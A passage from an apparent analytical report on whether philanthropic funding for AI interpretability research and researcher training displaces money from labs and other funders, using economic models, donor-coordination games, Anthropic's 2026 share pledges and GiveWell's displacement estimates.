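The figures for capabilities work are small but inconsistent. In the survey behind *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni said they worked on capabilities. Two were at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, though one combined this with alignment. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Someone from MATS later wrote that alumni in safety jobs outnumbered those in capabilities jobs by eight to one, which would put about 10 per cent in capabilities if 80 per cent are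 in safety.

### Why a company might not pay for training

The economist Gary Becker (not the Becker who surveyed R&D subsidies) explained in the 1960s why companies are reluctant to pay to teach skills that are useful to other employers. Suppose a new researcher is worth $150,000 a year to any lab, and training raises this to $250,000. A lab that pays for the training might try to recover the cost by paying the researcher $200,000 afterwards. But a rival that spent nothing on training can offer $240,000. To keep the researcher, the first lab has to pay close to $250,000, which leaves almost nothing to cover the training.

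Becker concluded that in a competitive labour market, workers pay for general skills themselves, often by accepting low wages while they learn. A company will pay for skills that only it can use, such as knowing its internal software, because no rival will offer higher wages for them.

Most interpretability training is general. Fellows can learn on open-weight models, publish their results and take their skills to any employer. If Becker's argument holds, labs would have paid for little of this training, so a training grant displaces little company money. The trainee gets most of the financial gain through a higher salary.

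Few lenders would accept a future career in AI safety as security for a loan, and a new graduate may have no savings. Even someone who can expect to earn an extra $100,000 a year may therefore be unable to pay for a 12-week course. A trainee who plans to work at a non-profit also has less reason to pay, because much of the benefit will go to the public rather than into their salary. The case for a grant is therefore strongest when the training is for non-profit work.

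The argument is weaker if researchers don't always take the highest offer. Someone who trusts one lab more than its rivals may stay there for less money. The lab can then keep part of the gain from training, which gives it a reason to pay for the training.

### What Anthropic pays for itself

Anthropic already pays for general training. It started a fellowship in 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people and now runs several groups a year. The current programme lasts four months, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week and covers about $15,000 a month in computing costs, for a total of roughly $127,000 per fellow, excluding office space and mentors' time. The weekly stipend is about three times what MATS pays, although MATS also provides housing and meals.

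Fellows mostly use open-source models and public APIs, and over 80 per cent of those in earlier groups produced papers. Becker's theory would predict that a company spends very little on training people in skills they can take to other employers. But Anthropic also gets to choose projects that fit its research priorities and to watch possible recruits work for four months before deciding whether to hire them.

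This information may be very valuable. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers at AI safety organisations have money and clearly need staff, but find too few candidates who are good enough. More than 35 per cent of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time to work on safety. If the fellowship's only purpose were recruitment, it would cost about $360,000 per hire. Anthropic also speaks approvingly of the many fellows who went on to do safety work elsewhere, so it may be funding the fellowship partly because it believes in the work.

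The fellowship shows that at least one lab will pay to train nearly employable people who want to work on its topics, but not that labs would train someone for a job at a non-profit that checks their claims. A foundation is therefore more likely to displace company money when it trains people for the labs than when it trains them for other employers.

Anthropic expanded its fellowship while MATS was also growing quickly, so MATS didn't lead Anthropic to leave training to philanthropists. Anthropic might have expanded faster without MATS, or it might never have started the fellowship if MATS hadn't shown that short fellowships work.

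### Are labs recruiting general engineers?

A lab might support interpretability training because it wants engineers for other work. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of why interpretability is so popular thought this was one reason labs like to support internships and mentoring in the subject. The skills also apply to ordinary machine-learning jobs, so the people they hire are more likely to move into capabilities later.

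Another commenter doubted that this was true of Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda mentors a group of MATS fellows. They didn't believe that hiring capabilities staff was one of the company's reasons for paying for this mentoring, or that anyone hiring for interpretability there expected recruits to switch to capabilities work. They conceded that this motive might explain some of the company's support for its safety team as a whole, and they found it plausible that Anthropic's interpretability team had the same motive when it hired junior staff.

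The first commenter accepted that Nanda might have unusual freedom, but was confident that Google DeepMind would be less happy for its employees to spend time mentoring if the results didn't impress other machine-learning researchers.

The two disagreed less about what trainees want. Both thought it likely that some people choose interpretability because it leads to well-paid engineering jobs. A third person asked whether interpretability might instead attract people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering. In either case, many trainees could easily take a capabilities job later, whatever the lab that mentored them intended.

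These are the impressions of people who know the field, and no lab has published evidence of its motives. The number of trainees who eventually change jobs matters more to a funder, and a survey could measure it.

### More researchers or higher pay?

A foundation can also increase the demand for interpretability researchers by giving university groups and non-profits money to hire them. This may have little effect if the supply of researchers is limited.

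Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most R&D spending goes on salaries. Higher pay attracts few additional scientists in the short run. Using American wage data, Goolsbee found that government R&D spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works may therefore be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Companies that get no government money must also pay scientists more, so they can afford less research.

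This could happen in interpretability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that labs employ all 200 of the world's interpretability researchers for $200,000 each, or $40 million a year. A foundation then gives outside groups $10 million a year to hire from the same 200 people. If the labs keep their budgets the same, total spending is $50 million and average pay rises to $250,000. The outside groups now employ 40 researchers and the labs employ 160. The field still has 200 researchers, and the grant has displaced research at the labs even though no lab cut its budget.

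If each 1 per cent rise in pay brings in 1 per cent more researchers, the same grant raises both pay and the number of researchers by about 12 per cent. The field gains about 24 people, whereas a funder who ignored the change in pay would have expected 50.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used the same reasoning to argue for training more scientists. Let E be spending on R&D, N the number of researchers and w their average pay. If salaries are the only cost, then

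E = N × w.

A government can raise total spending on researchers (E) through tax credits or research grants, but if the number of researchers (N) is fixed, only their wage (w) can rise. The policy may still look successful, because any one company that gets a grant can hire more people.

Romer thought American policy had neglected this problem for 20 years. Raising R&D spending by 1 per cent of national income would have cost about $100 billion a year and, at $200,000 per worker, required another 500,000 workers. Students could hardly respond to higher pay if they didn't know about it. Romer's research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none provided the information. Seven of ten business schools included it in their first reply. Romer proposed training grants for universities and a new kind of graduate fellowship, among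 other measures.

A programme like MATS is a small version of this policy. Suppose training adds 20 people to the 200 in the example, and employers still spend $50 million in total. Average pay falls from $250,000 to about $227,000, so the labs can employ 176 researchers for the $40 million that used to pay for 160. A training grant can therefore subsidise company hiring and still be additional, since the field in this example also grows by 20 people, 4 of whom work outside the labs.

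This also qualifies Becker's conclusion that the benefit of general training goes to the trainee. One extra trainee has almost no effect on pay and so keeps nearly all the benefit. But when a programme trains hundreds of people for a small field, pay falls for everyone in it, and some of the benefit goes to employers.

The supply of interpretability researchers is probably not as fixed as in the example. Beginners can come from the much larger market for machine-learning engineers, where a $10 million grant would hardly affect pay. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for the summer of 2026, and it made about 120 offers. Experienced researchers are harder to find, and a training programme needs some of them as mentors. Mentoring takes time away from their own research, and the size of the grant doesn't reflect that lost time.

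### The cost of one more safety researcher

The cost of a training place is easy to find compared with the cost of an additional safety researcher. Let c be the cost per trainee, p the share of trainees who go into safety research, and a the share of those who would have done so without the programme. The cost of each additional researcher is then

c/(p(1 − a)).

Suppose a foundation pays $8 million to train 100 people, so c is $80,000. Suppose also that 80 of them go into safety research, as at MATS, and that labs hire half of those 80. The people labs hire are probably more likely to have succeeded anyway, because they can meet a very high standard. The table assumes that 80 per cent of the lab hires and 40 per cent of the others would have succeeded without the training. All these numbers are illustrative except the 80 people who go into safety research.

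| Employer | Trainees hired for safety research | Would have entered the field anyway | Additional researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Other organisations | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 80 | 48 | 32 |

The $8 million comes to $100,000 for each of the 80 researchers, or $250,000 for each of the 32 additional ones. The cost per additional researcher depends heavily on a, the share who are not additional, which is 0.6 here. It would be about $143,000 if a were 0.3 and $1 million if a were 0.9.

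Nobody knows the true value of *a*. In an older comment, written when MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants, Kidd argued that it rejected many capable people who then couldn't find anything better. This suggests that even talented people can struggle to enter the field without help. But a selective programme also tends to choose the people most likely to manage without it, and MATS has since become more selective.

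Asya reports that in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people in the field, 60 per cent of respondents named a programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS, which was still young, and seven named one of two bootcamps run by the non-profit Redwood Research, including REMIX, which taught mechanistic interpretability. The survey mostly reached people who had entered the field or were likely to, so it can show that programmes influenced them but not how many would have entered the field anyway.

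Without a grant, some people would still have entered the field, but later. One person quoted in Asya's post thought they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but said a grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. If the 48 trainees who would have entered anyway each start a year earlier, and a career lasts ten years, the programme gains the equivalent of another 4.8 careers. That would lower the cost per additional researcher from $250,000 to about $217,000.

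Other adjustments raise the cost per added researcher. In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A better CV or reference may help an employer recognise a good researcher it would otherwise have missed, or it may only decide which of two equally good candidates gets the job. If half of the eight additional lab hires take jobs that other safety researchers would have filled, and the displaced researchers leave the field, the programme has added 28 researchers at about $286,000 each.

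None of these figures measures how much money the labs save. If the labs would otherwise have trained ten more fellows themselves, at Anthropic's cost of $127,000 each, the programme frees $1.27 million of their money, and its displacement rate is about 0.16. That is much lower than the 60 per cent share of new safety researchers who would have entered the field anyway. Many of those people would have paid their own way or learned at a university, so a training grant can add no researchers and still save the labs no money.

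Trainees who go into capabilities also affect the result. At MATS's ratio of eight safety researchers to one capabilities researcher, the programme would produce 10 capabilities researchers alongside the 80 in safety. Even if all 10 would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities, each would have to do more than 3.2 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to outweigh the 32 additional safety researchers.

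The person from MATS who gave the ratio thought the truth was far from that. They guessed that one typical new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10, largely because so few people work on safety. A critic replied that much safety research only makes current models reliable enough for companies to keep building stronger ones. Someone who agrees with the critic would consider the work of some of the 80 safety researchers harmful.

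### When a job at a lab is the aim

So far this section has treated safety researchers as equally valuable wherever they work. But a funder may want to place people in labs, because only a lab's own staff can routinely study the inside of its closed models. Staff are also better placed to get an interpretability tool used on a product before release. One of the people Asya considers to be doing high-impact work attended REMIX, interned at Redwood Research and eventually joined OpenAI.

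Access is a weaker reason to work inside a lab for interpretability researchers than for some other safety researchers. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that researchers outside the labs keep producing excellent interpretability work on open-weight models, which are now about as capable as the frontier models of the recent past. Researchers inside a lab also depend on managers for time and computing power, which was a problem for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

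Asya, who works at Coefficient Giving, thinks many of the people now joining larger organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, could do more good by starting or helping to lead programmes that bring others into the field.

Suppose an additional safety researcher at a lab is worth q times as much as one elsewhere. The example programme then produces the equivalent of 8q + 24 researchers outside labs. If q is 3, the total is 48, at about $167,000 each. If the funder sets q to 0 because it thinks labs should pay for their own staff, the total is 24, at about $333,000 each.

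A funder can't take credit for the 32 lab hires who would have entered the field without its help, however much it values lab jobs. If its only aim were to put more safety researchers into labs, it would have spent $8 million to add eight, or $1 million each. The labs could probably recruit them for less, since Anthropic's fellowship costs about $360,000 per hire, although some of those hires would presumably have joined Anthropic anyway.

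Whether a lab's safety team grows also depends on whether it is short of good candidates or of funding. If a lab has money for ten researchers but can find only eight who are good enough, two more trained people will make the team larger. Two more applicants will only give the lab a better choice of staff if all ten jobs are already filled. Kidd's account of hiring suggests that many safety teams are short of good candidates, but a foundation should ask the labs that hire its trainees whether this is true of them.

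## Who displaces whom when lab wealth also funds charities?

Displacement is easiest to trace when a foundation and a lab have separate money, because the foundation pays for the grant and the lab keeps any saving. By late 2026, the two sources of money overlapped. Much of the money that might pay for interpretability in the next few years is in shares of AI companies, and many of the people who will give it away work for those companies.

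### Where the money for AI safety comes from

A rough tally from August 2026 gives these annual figures for six funders. They cover AI safety as a whole and don't separate out interpretability.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
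| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds up its published grants and leaves out any it kept private. The 2026 figures are mostly the compiler's guesses. Longview's is double what it seems to have moved in the first half of the year. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation starts from $130 million in announced grants and a plan to give $1 billion to all its causes. The foundation's AI programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so interpretability may get very little of the $250 million. Some money may be counted twice, because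 funders sometimes give through one another.

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the six funders' total falls from about 75 per cent to 57 per cent, even though its own giving more than doubles. A group that could once ask only one large foundation can now ask several, so it is more likely that another funder would have made any particular grant.

### Anthropic's shares

The tally is out of date because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported an offer price of $83 a share. The company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One founder, Chris Olah, leads Anthropic's interpretability research. Financial Express' *Anthropic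 IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reported that Forbes put his wealth at about $20 billion. If nearly all of that is Anthropic stock, his pledge comes to about $16 billion, or 16 times what Coefficient Giving may spend on all AI safety work this year.

The company and the rest of its staff have promised more. Anthropic is putting 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $80 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. It also matches employees' share donations, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half of its employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion and that the company may add $53 billion in matching shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch's interviews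 suggested that AI safety research would be among the main recipients.

Little of this money has arrived. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and some will put them into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors choose the final recipients later. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. But a small fraction of the total would be enough to change interpretability. One per cent of the $156 billion, spread over ten years, would give the field $156 million a year.

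Displacing donations from a lab's staff has a different effect from displacing its research budget, because the savings go to different uses. Suppose staff donors would have covered 80 per cent of a foundation's $1 million grant, and they give the freed $800,000 to charities that do 60 per cent as much good per dollar as interpretability work. The grant is still worth $680,000 of interpretability work. Now suppose the lab's research budget would have covered the same 80 per cent, and the lab spends the savings on capabilities work that does 40 cents of harm per dollar. The grant then does a net $120,000 of harm. The displacement rate is 0.8 in both cases, so a foundation also needs to know whether the money would have come from staff donors or the research budget.

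The Public Benefit Fund falls somewhere between company money and philanthropy. It will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, and in October Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund. If the fund paid a university group for a study that Anthropic's researchers would otherwise have commissioned, Anthropic's charitable money would displace its own research spending.

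Labs also use charitable giving to compete for staff. OpenAI let employees donate their vested shares in November 2025, after a delay of about 18 months that frustrated many of them. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) noted that Anthropic already offered to match such gifts. Some of the matching money may therefore substitute for higher pay.

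### Grants from companies and from rival foundations

Labs also make research grants directly. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI, including interpretability. Its partner in the scheme was Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, so the money was partly philanthropic from the start. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team five months later, which illustrates why a university group can't count on a company scheme to outlast its first grant.

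If a scheme has a fixed budget, displacing one of its grants does little damage, because the money goes to the next applicant. Much the same is true when foundations displace each other. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for a pilot programme in interpretability, offering $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years. Applicants could also request computing resources and would get software engineering help. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* describes the aim as finding and correcting deceptive behaviour in AI models. Some of this work is close to what a lab would want for its own chatbots, so a lab might have funded it, but Coefficient Giving might have too.

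Both foundations were already paying for similar research at Ohio State University. *Event Recap* (2026), from the university's TDAI, lists a $500,000 Schmidt grant for AI safety and more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving for work that included unintended behaviour by AI agents. The university's fundraising office keeps a database of over 800 private funding opportunities and helps staff apply. A professor whom one foundation turns down will probably try the other, so displacement between the two is likely. This is fairly harmless if each foundation would spend the freed money on its next-best safety project. It would be worse if both held back, each expecting the other to fund the work.

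### The waiting game

GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If Alice learns that Bob plans to give, she can give her money to something else. The same is true for Bob, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give first.

A foundation and a lab can be in the same position. Suppose a project costs $1 million and each values it at $1.5 million, measured by what their money could otherwise achieve. If both offer to pay, they split the cost. The table shows what each gains, in millions of dollars, with the foundation's gain first.

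| | Lab pays | Lab waits |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation pays | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| Foundation waits | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

The foundation and the lab would each rather pay for the whole project than lose it, but would most like the other to pay. The foundation waits if it is sure the lab will pay, and pays if it is sure the lab won't. Suppose neither can predict the other, and let p be the chance that the lab pays. The foundation expects to gain 0.5 + 0.5p by paying and 1.5p by waiting, and these are equal when p is 0.5. The same goes for the lab. If each pays half the time, nobody funds the project in a quarter of cases, although both think it is worth more than it costs.

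The delay gets worse if the funders can try again every year until somebody pays, even if each year's delay cuts both funders' gains by a fifth. Waiting is then less risky, because a project that nobody funds this year can still be funded later. Solving the same equation with this option gives a p of only about 0.10, so in about four cases out of five, nobody pays in the first year.

These numbers are illustrative, but the timing of Anthropic's wealth creates this temptation. A foundation that gets a request in December 2026 might reasonably wait to see what Anthropic's staff do in spring, when the staff might assume, also with reason, that Coefficient Giving has already dealt with the best proposals.

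A funder that expects new donors can also spend faster, since it has less need to save for later years. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for this kind of work in future. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said Coefficient Giving might grow a lot because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends".

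### How GiveWell and Good Ventures tried to share costs

Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, expected to give slightly more to GiveWell's top charities in 2014 than all individual donors combined. It announced its grants before most people donated so that their choices would still make a difference. If it had waited until the end of the year and then topped up each charity to a target, it would have cancelled out almost all the effect of those choices.

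Another donor privately told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should get $6.3 million in total, while the donor would have gone as high as $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have steered $1 million of other people's money away from SCI, leaving it with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the year, SCI would have got $7.3 million, so telling GiveWell early would have cost SCI $1 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those totals, and the donor agreed that this was fair.

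A year later, GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compared three rules. Under "funging", Good Ventures would wait and fill whatever funding gaps remained, which would fully fund every top charity but teach other donors not to give. Under "matching", it would give a dollar for each dollar from individuals, which would give them a stronger reason to donate but also let them decide how much Good Ventures spent and on what. Under "splitting", it would pay a fixed share of each gap regardless of what anyone else did.

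GiveWell chose to split the funding with other donors. It recommended that Good Ventures pay for all of the most valuable opportunities, which came to $24.9 million, and half of a larger set that was also good enough to fund, for a total of about $44.4 million. In 2016, Good Ventures switched to a budget that didn't depend on the size of the charities' funding gaps. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and giving now vs later 2016 update* (2016) explains that Good Ventures still didn't want a reputation for filling every gap, because this would drive other donors away from the causes it cared about.

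The economist S. Nageeb Ali had never heard of splitting, but told Open Philanthropy (2016) that it was a defensible solution because it didn't require negotiating with every donor. Hoffman, in *GiveWell*, a critique of the charity evaluator, replied that splitting made sense only if donors were very bad at cooperating, which nobody had seriously tested. Hoffman also thought 50 per cent was too small a share for a donor as rich as Good Ventures.

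Splitting has another weakness if a funding gap can carry over from one year to the next. Suppose a foundation pays half of a $1 million gap this year and half of what remains each year after. If a lab contributes $200,000 this year, the foundation saves $100,000 next year, $50,000 the year after, and so on. These savings eventually add up to $200,000, so the lab's contribution has only brought the funding forward. This problem doesn't arise when the gap can't carry over, as with funding for a test that has to happen before a model's release.

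### Which rule could work with a lab?

By offering to pay only a fixed share of a project's cost, a foundation can draw money from a lab that would never pay for the whole project. If the project still costs $1 million but is worth only $800,000 to the lab, the lab won't fund it alone. If the lab expects the foundation to fill any gap, it contributes nothing and the foundation pays $1 million. But if the foundation offers half and the lab believes it won't go higher, the lab gains $300,000 by paying the rest.

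The risk is that the project is worth even less to the lab, so that it refuses and the project dies. Let V be the project's value to the foundation in millions of dollars, and q the chance that the lab accepts. Paying in full gains the foundation V − 1, and offering half gains q(V − 0.5) on average. Offering half is therefore better if

q > (V − 1)/(V − 0.5).

The lab has to be more than 50 per cent likely to accept if V is 1.5, and more than 80 per cent likely if V is 3. This supports GiveWell's decision to pay in full for the best opportunities and risk a refusal only on the rest. The required probability is lower if the lab would otherwise spend its half on something harmful, because the foundation then also gains by diverting that money.

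The foundation has to keep to its funding rule, because a lab that has seen it rescue three half-funded projects will wait for it to rescue the fourth. This is harder when a good research group will have to lay people off. Announcing a grant early helps only if the grant leaves part of the cost uncovered.

Matching a lab's donations is riskier than matching the public's. If a foundation promised a dollar for every dollar that labs gave to outside interpretability research, the labs would choose the projects. They would probably choose tools for their own models, so the foundation would pay half the cost of the work it considered most likely to happen anyway.

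Talking directly to a lab may work better than any fixed rule, because a lab is one organisation and GiveWell's rules were mostly for thousands of donors it couldn't negotiate with. GiveWell found that it could often agree on a fair split with another major donor. But a lab that wants the foundation to pay has a reason to understate its own interest, and it may stop sharing its plans if every disclosure leads the foundation to cut a grant. The compromise over SCI suggests that if a lab discloses a planned $1 million gift to a group, the foundation could reduce its own grant by only $500,000, leaving the group with $500,000 more than it would have had without the gift.

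None of this applies to a test of the lab's own claims. GiveWell thought other donors' incentives mattered less when an opportunity had no other logical supporters. A test that might embarrass a lab has few logical supporters, so a foundation that wants the test done should expect to pay for all of it.

### When the donor owns part of the lab

A donor with shares in a lab profits a little when a grant saves the lab money. If a donor who owns 1 per cent of Anthropic makes a $10 million grant that frees $4 million at the company, and the company's value rises by the amount it saves, the donor gains $40,000, which is too little to be a motive for the grant.

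The donor has far more at stake in what the research finds. At the offer price, a 1 per cent holding was worth about $15 billion. If a test showed that Anthropic's interpretability tools missed obvious deception, and its shares fell by only 0.1 per cent, the donor would lose $15 million, more than the cost of the grant. By comparison, the shares ended their first day of trading 17 per cent above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). A shareholder may therefore prefer funding a useful tool to funding a hostile test, even though the tool is more likely to displace the lab's money.

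Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. This deals with their personal conflict of interest, but a charity that holds lab shares still has more money for its mission when the lab does well. The OpenAI Foundation is in the same position. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may have an even stronger interest in the company's success, because the board can give it another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. After the first such rise, those shares would be worth about $42 billion.

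Such interests are hard to avoid altogether. Financial Express reported that Alphabet owns nearly 10 per cent of Anthropic and Amazon close to 11 per cent, so anyone whose wealth is in large technology companies probably has a small stake in a lab. A foundation can at least publish its holdings and let people without shares choose which tests to fund.

If AI shares crashed, labs might cut their research budgets just as donors who hold those shares became poorer. Other funders would then be less likely to pay for any given project, so a foundation with its money invested elsewhere would displace less of their money and achieve more. The Nasdaq stock index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October by the time Anthropic listed.

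### When a charity depends on a lab

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would give $150 million to place coaches with non-profits and help them use AI. The headline of *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes the objection that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Public First Action, an advocacy group that Anthropic donates to, has drawn a similar suspicion. Anthropic responded that the policies the group supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a group that depends on Anthropic's money would publish a damaging report about Anthropic.

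A research group that needs its grant renewed next year can work out which projects might annoy the funder, even if the lab never threatens anyone. The group may choose a safer question or describe a failed test more gently, and outsiders won't see the report it would otherwise have written.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors, points out that a charity's money is fungible too. Earmarking a lab's gift therefore doesn't protect the group. If a lab gives $1 million for a software tool, the group may spend its own $1 million on testing labs' claims. But if the lab withdraws, the group has to drop the tool or take money from the tests.

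In that situation, a foundation might want to displace the lab. If tests the lab funds are worth much less than independent ones, the foundation's money can keep most of its value even if it replaces the lab's entire grant for testing.

Gifts from a lab's employees probably leave a group freer than a grant from the lab would, since no manager decides whether to renew the gifts. Some of Anthropic's staff may be keen to fund its critics. But they are also shareholders, and a group that gets most of its income from a few hundred of them would have to consider how they might react to a report that lowers the value of their shares.

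## How can a funder find out whether a grant is additional?

A funder can't observe what would have happened without its grant, but it can reasonably estimate this in four steps. First, it identifies the other funder most likely to step in. Second, it estimates how likely that funder would be to do so, and after how long a delay. Third, it estimates what that funder would do with the money it saves if the grant is made. Finally, it varies these guesses to see whether its decision changes. The first three steps largely follow GiveWell's practice with malaria grants.

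### Who would step in, and when?

A funder can consider each possible alternative funder separately, because "somebody would probably have paid" is too vague to check. For malaria medicine in Sokoto, GiveWell considered the Nigerian government separately from the two large international malaria funders, and put the government's chance of paying at roughly zero. For an interpretability grant, the alternatives are particular labs, investors and foundations, and the kind of work suggests which to consider first.

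A funder can also overlook another source of what it is paying for. GiveWell acknowledges in *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* that it typically assumed only 5 per cent of people would get bednets outside the campaigns it funds, in line with trials about 30 years old. Newer evidence suggests the share may be higher. In interpretability, a lab may produce the same result with its own staff even if it never funds the applicant.

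If the other funder would have acted later, the grant makes the work happen sooner. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million grant for a study that, without the grant, a lab would certainly do and publish two years later. The results will be useful for eight years, until the models they describe go out of use. The lab's version would be useful for only six of those years, so the grant adds a quarter of the study's value, or $250,000. But the lab saves the whole $1 million. If the lab's spending of that money does more than 25 cents of harm per dollar, the grant does more harm than good.

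How much the grant adds depends heavily on how long the results stay useful. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on judging spending proposals, discounts most later benefits by 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a two-year delay reduces the study's value by less than 7 per cent, and the grant adds only about $66,000. This estimate would be reasonable for a theory that remains useful indefinitely. A safety test that must be run before a model's release may be worthless two years later, in which case the grant adds the full $1 million.

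Let p be the chance that the other funder would eventually do the work, and s the share of the work's value lost by waiting. Using v and u as before for the value per dollar of the work and of the freed money, each dollar of the grant is worth

v − p(1 − s)v + pu.

This is the earlier net-value formula, with a lower value for work that arrives late.

### What would happen to the freed money?

The value of freed money depends on whose it is. GiveWell assumes that an extra dollar from Gavi, which funds vaccines, does less than half as much good as one from the Global Fund. GiveWell based its Global Fund figure on how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money in the past.

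A foundation could try something similar with labs by finding out what happened the last time one finished or cancelled an interpretability project. Former employees may know whether the team got another safety project or lost its computing time. One past case is weak evidence, but it is better than assuming that all the money a lab saves goes to capabilities.

One displacement can also lead to another. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, points out that a donor might otherwise have given the money to another organisation, saved it or spent it. If a lab gives its freed money to a second university group, that money may displace another foundation's funding there. A funder can usually stop tracing these effects after one or two steps, because each step is more speculative than the last.

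### Which guesses could change the decision?

*The Green Book* recommends calculating switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to move before a proposal stopped being worth the money. Suppose the lab in the example has only a 50 per cent chance of doing the study, the delay would still be two years, and the freed money would do neither good nor harm. With v at 1, the $1 million grant is worth $625,000. Suppose also that the foundation's next best grant would be worth $550,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

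| Guess | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case | Switching value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lab does the study (50%) | 80%: $400,000 | 20%: $850,000 | 60% |
| Delay (2 years) | None: $500,000 | 4 years: $750,000 | About 10 months |
| Value of freed money per dollar (0) | −0.4: $425,000 | 0.4: $825,000 | −0.15 |

Changing any of the three guesses could reverse the decision. The foundation might start by checking the delay, because the lab's current plans are easier to learn than its future use of savings. It should also change the guesses together, since a lab that is very keen on a study will probably do it soon. With an 80 per cent chance and no delay, the grant is worth only $200,000.

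A funder can sometimes make a decision despite great uncertainty about displacement. GiveWell's best guess in *Center for Global Development* (2024) was that displacement reduced the value of malaria medicine in Burkina Faso by 43 per cent, with an even chance that the true figure lay between 23 and 64 per cent. Across that range, the medicine was 11 to 24 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell's bar for its top charities was eight times, so a better estimate within the range wouldn't have changed its decision.

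### Following up rejected applicants

A funder can check its guesses by finding out what happened to projects it didn't fund. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) did this for five bednet distributions that the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) considered in 2012 and 2013 but did not fund. GiveWell identified these distributions from archived versions of AMF's list of future distributions. It then asked AMF and two outside malaria experts what had happened, and checked their accounts against the Global Fund's reports where it could.

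GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF’s bednet distributions if AMF hadn’t?* estimates that a net lasts about 27 months on average. The last column compares each delay with that lifespan as a rough measure of how much protection people lost by waiting.

| Country | Nets AMF considered | Who filled the gap | Delay | Share of a net's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.5 to 1.8 million | A major funder | A couple of months | 7% |
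| Senegal | 600,000 | PMI | About 6 months | 22% |
| Sierra Leone | Over 3 million | Global Fund and others | 6 to 9 months | 22 to 33% |
| Togo | 500,000 | Red Cross and UN Foundation | At least 18 months | At least 67% |
| Cameroon | 2 to 12 million | Global Fund and government (planned) | About 3 years | Over 100% |

Other funders eventually paid for all five distributions, or agreed to, but the delays average about 45 per cent of a net's life, if Cameroon counts as 100 per cent and Togo as 67. On this rough measure, almost half of what AMF would have paid for was additional. Someone who asked only whether another funder stepped in would miss this and conclude that AMF's money would have added nothing. In Sierra Leone, the delayed distribution took place during an Ebola outbreak, and one of the experts thought worn-out nets had probably contributed to a rise in malaria in Cameroon.

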